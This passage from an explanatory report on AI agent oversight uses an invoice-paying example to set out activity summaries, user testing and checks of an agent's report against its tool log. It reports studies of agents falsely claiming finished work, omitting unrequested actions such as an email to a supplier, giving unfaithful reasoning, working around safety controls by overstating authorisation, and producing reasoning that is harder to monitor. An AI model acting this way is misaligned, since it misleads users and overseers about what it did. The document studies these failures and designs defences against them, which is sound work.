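The researchers then tested checkpoints with 48 people and a simulated agent that made mistakes copied from real ones. Each person did a shopping task, an image-editing task and a cooking game, both with checkpoints and with a single check at the end. Checkpoints reduced the time by 13.54%, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them.

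These results concern time and preference. The model assumes that someone who checks a step will see whether it is wrong, and it measures only time, not money. Both limitations matter for payments. An assistant should pause before an irreversible action even if the model predicts that continuing would be quicker. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes asking after such an action as "notification rather than control".

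A summary is always too late in this sense, but it is the only one of the four formats that covers whatever happened, including actions nobody thought to put a checkpoint on. The developers in Dhanorkar's study discussed reviewing finished work more than any other form of oversight, but they took shortcuts there too, such as skimming and relying on test results. They trusted the agent most in areas they knew least about. One developer released a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding the code "looked legit".

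### An activity summary in three layers

In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies, people wanted an overview from which they could open the details. They also wanted to know what the agent had assumed and what it had failed to find. A summary of the invoice task can provide this in three layers. The employee sees only the outcome at first, along with anything she didn't ask for:

> **Paid: 3 invoices, 1,840 euros in total**
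>
> **You didn't ask for this:** The assistant emailed Northgate Supplies to say that you had paid invoice 2088. Nobody reviewed the email first.
>
> See payments and email / See everything

"See payments and email" opens the second layer, which lists the actions that had consequences and what she can still do about each:

| What the assistant did | Who allowed it | Can you undo it? |
|---|---|---|
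| Paid Northgate Supplies 640 euros | You | Yes, until 5 p.m. today: **Ask the bank to stop it** |
| Paid Alder Office 760 euros | You | Yes, until 5 p.m. today: **Ask the bank to stop it** |
| Paid Brook Logistics 440 euros | You | Yes, until 5 p.m. today: **Ask the bank to stop it** |
| Emailed Northgate Supplies: "Hello, we paid invoice 2088 this morning. Kind regards" | Nobody reviewed it | No: **Write a follow-up** |

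> The assistant did **not pay** an invoice for 310 euros from Alder Office. The invoice is due next Monday, and the assistant took "this week" to end on Sunday.

The last line shows why the assistant opened four attachments to pay three invoices. It also lets the employee correct an assumption that a list of completed actions would not reveal.

The third layer is the full record of the 20 tool calls, in order, with their results. It should use plain names, such as "Read an email from Brook Logistics", and keep the technical names for the administrator. The 12 emails can first appear as one line that she can expand. Most days she won't open this layer, but if a supplier disputes a payment, the explanation may be in an attachment that the shorter layers left out.

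The program needs a rule for what counts as unrequested. A reasonable one is to list any action with one of Yan's four consequences (spending, sending, deleting or opening private information), unless her instruction covers it. If this is unclear, the program should list the action. Smaller unrequested actions, such as an extra search, can stay in the third layer, because people will soon stop reading a warning that appears after every task.

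The second layer also needs a line about any requests the user refused. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues had refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and carried on working. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the agent's new approach respected those refusals. If the employee had refused a payment to Alder Office, the summary should include the refusal and what the assistant did next.

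For a longer task, the agent can group similar actions, as in "Sent 38 reminders to customers", but it should list exceptions separately. If one of the 38 went to a competitor, the user couldn't tell from the total. Work by sub-agents belongs under the same headings, since the user gave one instruction and doesn't need to know how the agent divided it.

When the program finds no unrequested actions, it should write "The record contains no other payments, messages or deletions" rather than "Nothing else happened", because the record may have gaps. As in a permission request, the names, amounts and times should come from the tool calls, not from the model.

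### Testing whether people understand it

People can like a summary and feel confident about it but still miss what matters, so the maker has to test what they understood. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends measuring whether people detect a problem, how well they respond, how long that takes them, how much mental effort it takes, and whether they recover from the damage. A small company can measure most of this in an afternoon.

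The test needs about 40 people who resemble the future users. They should handle invoices or do similar work, not work in software, and have had no part in designing the summary. Each person reads an instruction, then a summary of what the assistant did. The maker records how long this takes, then removes the summary before asking questions so that people can't look up the answers.

Everyone sees two summaries in random order, one with an unrequested action and one without. Without the clean summary, someone who suspects everything would get a perfect score. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which tested how people review an AI's plans for writing tasks, used a similar mix. It planted mistakes that an AI could plausibly make, included plans with no error and showed everyone the same material.

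The maker should write down the pass marks before the first person takes part:

| Question | Correct answer | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| What did the assistant do? | It paid three invoices and emailed Northgate | 37 of 40 |
| Did it do anything you hadn't asked for? | Yes, the email | 37 of 40 |
| What can you still reverse, and until when? | The payments, until 5 p.m. today | 37 of 40 |
| For the clean summary: did it do anything you hadn't asked for? | No | 36 of 40 |

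The open question comes first because the next one hints that something may be wrong.

The pass mark is 37 out of 40, higher than the goal of at least 80% of users noticing the email, because a test of 40 people gives only a rough estimate. If 32 of them noticed it, which is exactly 80%, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 65% to 90%. With a mark of 37, a summary that works for only 80% of people would pass by luck about 3% of the time, while one that works for 95% would pass about 86% of the time. The 80% goal is itself a choice, and a firm whose assistant makes large payments should aim higher.

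The maker should also ask how sure people are of each answer. If people who miss the email are very sure that nothing unusual happened, the summary has the same problem as Grunde-McLaughlin's improved display. Testing another 40 people with the plain list of 20 tool calls would show whether the summary helps.

The unrequested action should vary from test to test. If every test involved an email to a supplier, a summary could pass because its designers had made such emails prominent, yet still hide a duplicate payment. If the summary fails, the maker should change it and test it on new people, keeping the same pass mark. Even a passing result applies only to people who are paying attention to a new summary, so a firm can repeat the test with its own staff after a few months of use.

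### What must stay open if the user doesn't look

Some people will be able to understand the summary but choose not to read it. For *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) interviewed ten women who had built or modified their own AI companions, agents with a lasting memory that can send messages and use tools by themselves. Nine described their companions as romantic partners, and some chose not to look at everything the agent did. One had gone to considerable trouble to give her companion an email account so that it could write to pen pals without her having to see the letters. Another rarely interfered with her companion's diaries, but stepped in when the companion revealed her occupation in a forum post.

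Feng and colleagues conclude that users shouldn't have to review everything an agent writes for itself. They propose "protective visibility", which means that two kinds of material stay open to inspection and correction however the user regards the agent:

- records about the user, including the agent's inferences, later changes to them and what a request to forget really deletes
- actions that affect the world outside the relationship, such as public posts, purchases and messages to other people

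The pen pal case shows why the list includes outside actions. The woman chose not to read the letters, but they went to real people who had no part in that choice.

The researchers also read the code of 12 open-source projects, including ordinary assistants, and found that users may never see changes to the records about them. An assistant called Leon marks a memory as deleted but permanently removes it only after a set period. An optional feature of OpenClaw condenses recent memories into a lasting file without notifying the user. The researchers didn't run the programs, and the interviews covered a small and unusual group, so protective visibility is a design proposal that still needs testing. The reasoning still applies to office assistants, because they also keep memories and write to strangers.

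The employee can therefore skip the list of emails that the assistant read, and she can leave the third layer closed for years. The supplier email has to remain available to her even if she dismisses the summary unread, because Northgate may reply to it. The same goes for anything the assistant remembers from the task. It might save the note "Likes to confirm payments to suppliers", although she never said so and the only evidence is an email that it sent without being asked. Next month it could write to all three suppliers on the strength of that note. GAIA, another assistant in the study, reduces this risk with an instruction to treat only the user's own statements as evidence about her. Where an assistant also saves its own guesses, it should list each one with its source and a button to delete it:

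> **Likes to confirm payments to suppliers**
>
> The assistant inferred this from an email that it sent on its own. You never said it.
>
> Keep / Correct / Delete

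## Checking the agent's own account of its work

The three-layer summary takes its names and amounts from tool calls. But most agents also finish with a message that the model writes, and a busy person may read nothing else. For the invoice task, it could be:

> I've paid the three invoices due this week, 1,840 euros in total. All three payments went through.

Everything in this message is true, but the employee wouldn't learn from it that the assistant had also emailed Northgate Supplies.

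### Record, report and reasons

The program around the model adds an entry to the record whenever it carries out a tool call. The record can have gaps, but its contents don't depend on how the model describes the task.

The agent's report is ordinary model output, and nothing forces it to match the tool calls. It can list actions the agent never took or omit some that it did.

An agent's stated reasons are also model output, and they can sound sensible without describing what led to the action. This applies both to the reasoning text that many models produce before they answer or act and to explanations a user asks for afterwards. For example, when Claude created an email draft without approval, its explanation to Michael and Roesner was that it had inferred permission, but the log showed that the program hadn't required approval for the draft.

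### Claims of work that never happened

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave 12 models five tasks that required reviewing a set of files, such as checking a payments service before release. The tools worked, and all the files together were short enough for each model to process at once. The researchers counted a file as read if even one line unique to it reached the model. Another model then compared the agent's final message and any saved report with the list of unread files.

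| Model | Reviews with an unread file | Claimed a full review | Didn't mention the gap | Disclosed the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 36 | 0 | 25 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 39 | 1 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 of 100 | 48 | 14 | 13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 of 100 | 34 | 22 | 3 |
| Grok 4.6 | 82 of 100 | 8 | 54 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 of 40 | 22 | 12 | 6 |
| All 12 models | 774 of 1,140 | 409 | 213 | 152 |

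Agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of the reviews, and 80.4% of the reports on those incomplete reviews were misleading. The instructions asked agents to report how they had scoped the review, so asking for this information isn't enough to get it.

The false claims also hid real problems. The researchers had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that disclosed a gap missed 76.8%, but their users knew the review was incomplete.

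Requiring agents to use sub-agents led them to read more files but didn't make their reports on incomplete reviews more honest. Smyth and colleagues also cite Anthropic's warning, in its documentation for Opus 5, that the model can pass on sub-agents' claims without checking them.

These rates don't apply to everyday tasks, such as an invoice task with 20 tool calls, where an agent has much less to skip. The researchers made the test tasks demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the tasks mostly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against it.

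*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) tested agents on tasks they couldn't complete, for instance by disabling every tool that could read the required file. According to Smyth and colleagues, those agents hid the obstacle and reported success. Smyth and colleagues' own results are more worrying, because nothing prevented the agents they tested from doing the work.

Developers also measure false reports, and some of the rates they find are much lower. According to Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5, which contains the model's test results, gives a 4.6% rate of dishonest code summaries, down from 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. But Fable 5 gave misleading reports on 40 of its 53 incomplete file reviews. A buyer therefore can't assume that a model that summarises code honestly will also be honest about how much of a long task it finished.

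Anthropic reported that the later Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it had completed a task. Anthropic's monitoring still found rare cases in which the model worked around safety controls, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. An agent's report is therefore weak evidence of what the user permitted, as well as of what the agent did.

### False claims in real coding sessions

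Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of 435 reports (37.24%). The reports came from SWE-chat, a public collection of coding sessions that developers agreed to record. The sessions come from public projects, and the percentage combines different agents, so it doesn't show which models are more reliable.

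Few of these errors were pure invention. The researchers separately classified 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. In 69.3% of these, the agent had overstated what its work achieved. One agent combined two versions of a program, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had uploaded the result to the wrong place. Another tested a plug-in for 19 milliseconds with a stand-in for the real software and told the user that it should start normally, but the plug-in froze the next time the user tried it.

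In these two cases, a log of successful tool calls would have seemed to support the agent's report. An office assistant could make the same mistake by writing "Northgate has received the money" when the record shows only that the bank accepted the payment instruction.

The time and effort needed to resolve a false claim varied widely. After a challenge, the median case took three more messages from the user and 5.57 minutes of recorded activity, while the average time was 12.71 minutes. These cases include only errors that somebody noticed.

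*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classifies users' accounts of agent failures, including 679 cases in which an agent misstated what it had done. In one, an agent reported updating 15 files, but one update had no effect because nothing in the program used the new code. People tend to write about failures, so the count doesn't measure how often users meet this problem.

### Omissions

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, used the same collection of sessions to measure how much agents leave out of their reports. The typical session had 59 actions, and the typical report contained four claims. On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the actions.

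That percentage doesn't measure dishonesty, since a report that covered everything would be as long as the log. The message about the invoices mentions only 3 of 20 tool calls, and the employee doesn't need a sentence about each of the 12 emails. But it leaves out one of the four actions that affected someone outside the firm. The useful measure is how many consequential actions a report omits, which the study did not calculate.

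Its other main finding suggests which actions those might be. The researchers sorted planned, executed and reported steps into six broad types, such as reading and writing, and compared their order. Reports resembled what the agents had done when they followed their plan, but the further the agents departed from it, the more the reports resembled the plan. The comparison is coarse because most reports contain so few claims, and it can't explain why this happens. But if the assistant planned to find the invoices and pay them, its report could easily omit an email that wasn't in the plan.

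### Why reports overstate success

Smyth and colleagues suspect that training is partly responsible. Developers train agents by rewarding results that look successful to a person or a grading program. If the grader reads only the final message, a convincing claim of completion can earn the same reward as a finished task, and honestly reporting that part of the task is unfinished might earn less.

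Smyth and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but they cite some support for it. OpenAI blamed false claims by o3, a 2025 model, on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. It responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The three GPT-5.6 models, which came after that change, still gave misleading reports on 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. The change may have helped with impossible tasks, but it didn't carry over to long tasks that could be completed.

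### Testing stated reasons with hints

To test whether a model reports the real reasons for its answers, researchers add a possible cause and check whether the model mentions it, since they can't look up the true reason. They ask a question once without a hint and once with one, such as "I think the answer is C". If the model answers C only with the hint, the hint probably caused that answer. The reasoning text is faithful in this respect if it acknowledges the hint, and unfaithful if it presents C as the result of independent work.

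A 2025 study by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic made this test well known by showing that reasoning models often don't acknowledge such hints. *Lie to Me* (2026) repeated the approach with newer tests and found that the result depends heavily on how the answers are marked. The share counted as faithful was 69.7% when a language model judged the answers and 82.6% when the researchers combined a search for set phrases with a different model. Most of the gap came from two kinds of hint, one of which tested whether the model would agree with someone to please them. A faithfulness percentage therefore means little unless the marking method is reported with it.

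*Lie to Me* also found that models acknowledged hints more often in their reasoning text than in their answers to users, so someone who reads only the answer is more likely to miss a hint's influence. But the reasoning text is becoming less dependable. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026), GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's because the model has more control over the text and is less likely to include incriminating information in it.

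An administrator can run a similar test on the invoice assistant. Suppose one of the 12 emails contained the line "please confirm once paid". She makes two copies of a test mailbox, removes the line from one, and has the assistant do the task 20 times with each, using fake payments. If it emails the supplier in 15 runs with the line and 1 run without it, the line is the main cause of the email, whatever reason the assistant gives. If the assistant mentions the line in only 6 of the 15 explanations, she knows not to rely on its explanations when investigating a real incident.

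Like the research, the test covers only the influence that someone thought to plant. A model that mentions the planted line could still leave out something else that affected it, such as a note in its memory.

### Full reasoning, a summary or nothing

Developers differ in how much of a model's reasoning they show users. When OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it hid the raw reasoning and showed a summary written by a model. OpenAI's stated reasons were the user's experience, its competitive position and the option of monitoring the hidden text. DeepSeek released R1 four months later with its reasoning fully visible, including to anyone who downloads the model.

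Records of real work may contain very little reasoning. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found reasoning in only 11.5% of the sessions they examined, and the typical passage was 40 characters long, about the length of "Check which invoices are due this week". They take this as a sign that the tools had saved summaries of the reasoning.

A summary is easier to read, but it adds another step at which information can be lost. Suppose the invoice assistant's reasoning includes "The supplier asks for confirmation, so I'll write to them". A summary that reads "Processed the invoices and finished related correspondence" leaves out the decision to write to the supplier, which the employee could have objected to. An interface should therefore label summaries as such, and an investigator should ask whether the full text still exists.

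### Whether reasons help people judge

The best argument for showing an agent's reasons is that people can use them to decide what to check. If the assistant writes that it emailed Northgate because an invoice included a request for confirmation, the employee can open that invoice. She may find that the request was genuine, or that someone had hidden an instruction in the attachment. Even an incomplete explanation is useful here, because she can test it against the invoice.

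*ReTrace* (2025) compared ways of displaying a model's reasoning in a small experiment. Some participants had more doubts after seeing the model repeatedly hesitate and check itself, while most of the others became more confident because they felt they understood the process better. The format hardly affected accuracy, with people judging 17 of 18 answers correctly with the raw text and 16 or 17 with the graphical displays. However, the questions were easy to verify, so there was little room for any display to help.

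The objection is that a fluent explanation makes people more willing to agree with an AI, whether or not they should. In the experiment reported in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants knew they had relevant information about "personality fit" that the AI lacked. They agreed with the AI in 77.3% of their final decisions when they saw no reasoning, 81.3% with brief reasoning and 81.7% with extensive reasoning. The increase of about four percentage points was small, but it was in the wrong direction for people who knew something the AI didn't. The employee is often in the same position. She may know, for example, that the firm is in a dispute with Northgate, which no email in the mailbox mentions.

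Extra detail made almost no difference in that experiment, so developers can't expect to solve the problem by showing more of the reasoning. Giving people reasons to doubt the AI may work better. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested counter-explanations, which argue against the AI's recommendation. When the system showed them only to people whose trust was high, over-reliance fell by 10–23% and the accuracy of final decisions improved by 8–20%. Showing them every time helped less, and in one setting people with high trust did worse than with none.

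A permission request that puts the assistant's reason next to the employee's instruction applies a similar idea, but no experiment has tested this pairing. A company could test whether reasons help its staff by borrowing the design of *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), which randomly assigned each participant to one format and showed them four correct and four incorrect AI answers. If a format makes people accept more of both the correct and the incorrect answers, it has raised their trust without improving their judgement.

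### What the agent should report without being asked

An agent should report three things even if the user doesn't ask: what failed, where it departed from the request, and what it isn't sure of. Yang and colleagues add that a claim of success should name what the agent worked on, how it checked the result, which record supports the claim and what it hasn't verified. For the invoice task, that could produce:

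> I paid three invoices: Northgate Supplies 640 euros, Alder Office 760 euros and Brook Logistics 440 euros. The bank accepted the payments. I haven't checked whether the money has arrived. I also emailed Northgate to say that you had paid. You didn't ask me to do this. I didn't pay Alder Office's other invoice, for 310 euros. It is due on Monday, and I wasn't sure whether you wanted it included.

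If the assistant failed to open an attachment, its account should say so first, because an unread invoice could change everything that follows. If a sub-agent made the payments, the assistant should either check the bank's reply itself or say that it is repeating the sub-agent's claim.

An agent's report can also be too cautious. An agent that adds "I can't be certain that any of this is correct" to every report never makes a false claim, but it gives the employee nothing to act on. Yang and colleagues therefore suggest testing the grader with an overstated report, an accurate report and an overly cautious report of the same work. The grader should give the work the same score each time, but give full marks for reporting only to the accurate report. Otherwise developers may train agents to avoid mistakes by leaving things out.

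### Comparing the report with the record

Since neither instructions nor training has made agents' reports reliable, the program running the agent should check each report before the user sees it. This is easiest if the agent attaches a tool call ID to every action it reports. The program can then compare the report with the log of tool calls to find reported actions that have no matching call and calls that the report omits.

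Starting with the report, it looks up each claim in the record. The opening message about the invoices passes:

| Claim in the report | What the record contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Paid three invoices | Three successful payments | Matches |
| 1,840 euros in total | 640 + 760 + 440 = 1,840 | Matches |
| All three payments went through | The bank accepted all three | Matches, if "went through" means accepted |

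A checker that stopped here would approve the message. It also has to start with the record and look for each consequential action in the report:

| Action in the record | In the report? |
|---|---|
| Payment to Northgate Supplies, 640 euros | Yes |
| Payment to Alder Office, 760 euros | Yes |
| Payment to Brook Logistics, 440 euros | Yes |
| Email to Northgate Supplies | **No** |

The program doesn't need to understand the email or work out why the assistant sent it. It needs only a list of the tools that spend, send, delete or open private information, and the IDs in the report. It can then add a line that the model has no power to remove:

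> **Missing from the assistant's report:** 1 email to Northgate Supplies, sent at 09:16. Read email

The program could also send the report back for correction. It should still save the first version, because an administrator who sees only corrected reports can't tell how often the agent leaves things out.

Claims about results need a different check. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that an agent had reported that all tests passed when it had only searched the test files, not run them. They suggest marking any claimed result if the log contains no action that could have verified it. The claim "Northgate has received the money" would be marked unless the assistant had looked for confirmation of receipt.

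When an agent's account is free text without IDs, a language model has to match its claims with the record, and these models vary greatly in quality. The model Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used was too lenient. It accepted 67% of 99 sampled claims, while a person who checked the same claims against the logs accepted 36%. The researchers reported this failure and drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts.

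Yang and colleagues had better results with FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra and a list of common kinds of false claim. It found 86.98% of the false claims in their test, and 90.93% of its alarms were correct. The same model without the list found only 59.71%. But the researchers developed and tested the detector on sessions from the same collection, and their labels may contain some of the same errors the detector makes.

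False alarms could outnumber correct ones where errors are rare, as with Claude Code's classifier. FaithDetector flagged about 2.2% of accurate claims, so if only 2% of an office assistant's claims were false, more than half of the alarms would be wrong. The program should therefore use exact matching for payments, messages and deletions, and use the model to check the remaining text.

Both methods depend on a complete record. If the email to Northgate is missing from the log, a report that omits it will still match the log. The administrator can at least test the comparison by altering accurate reports. She can delete the sentence about the email, change 1,840 euros to 1,480, or add a payment that never happened. She should also include some unaltered reports, to count the false alarms as well as the errors the program misses.
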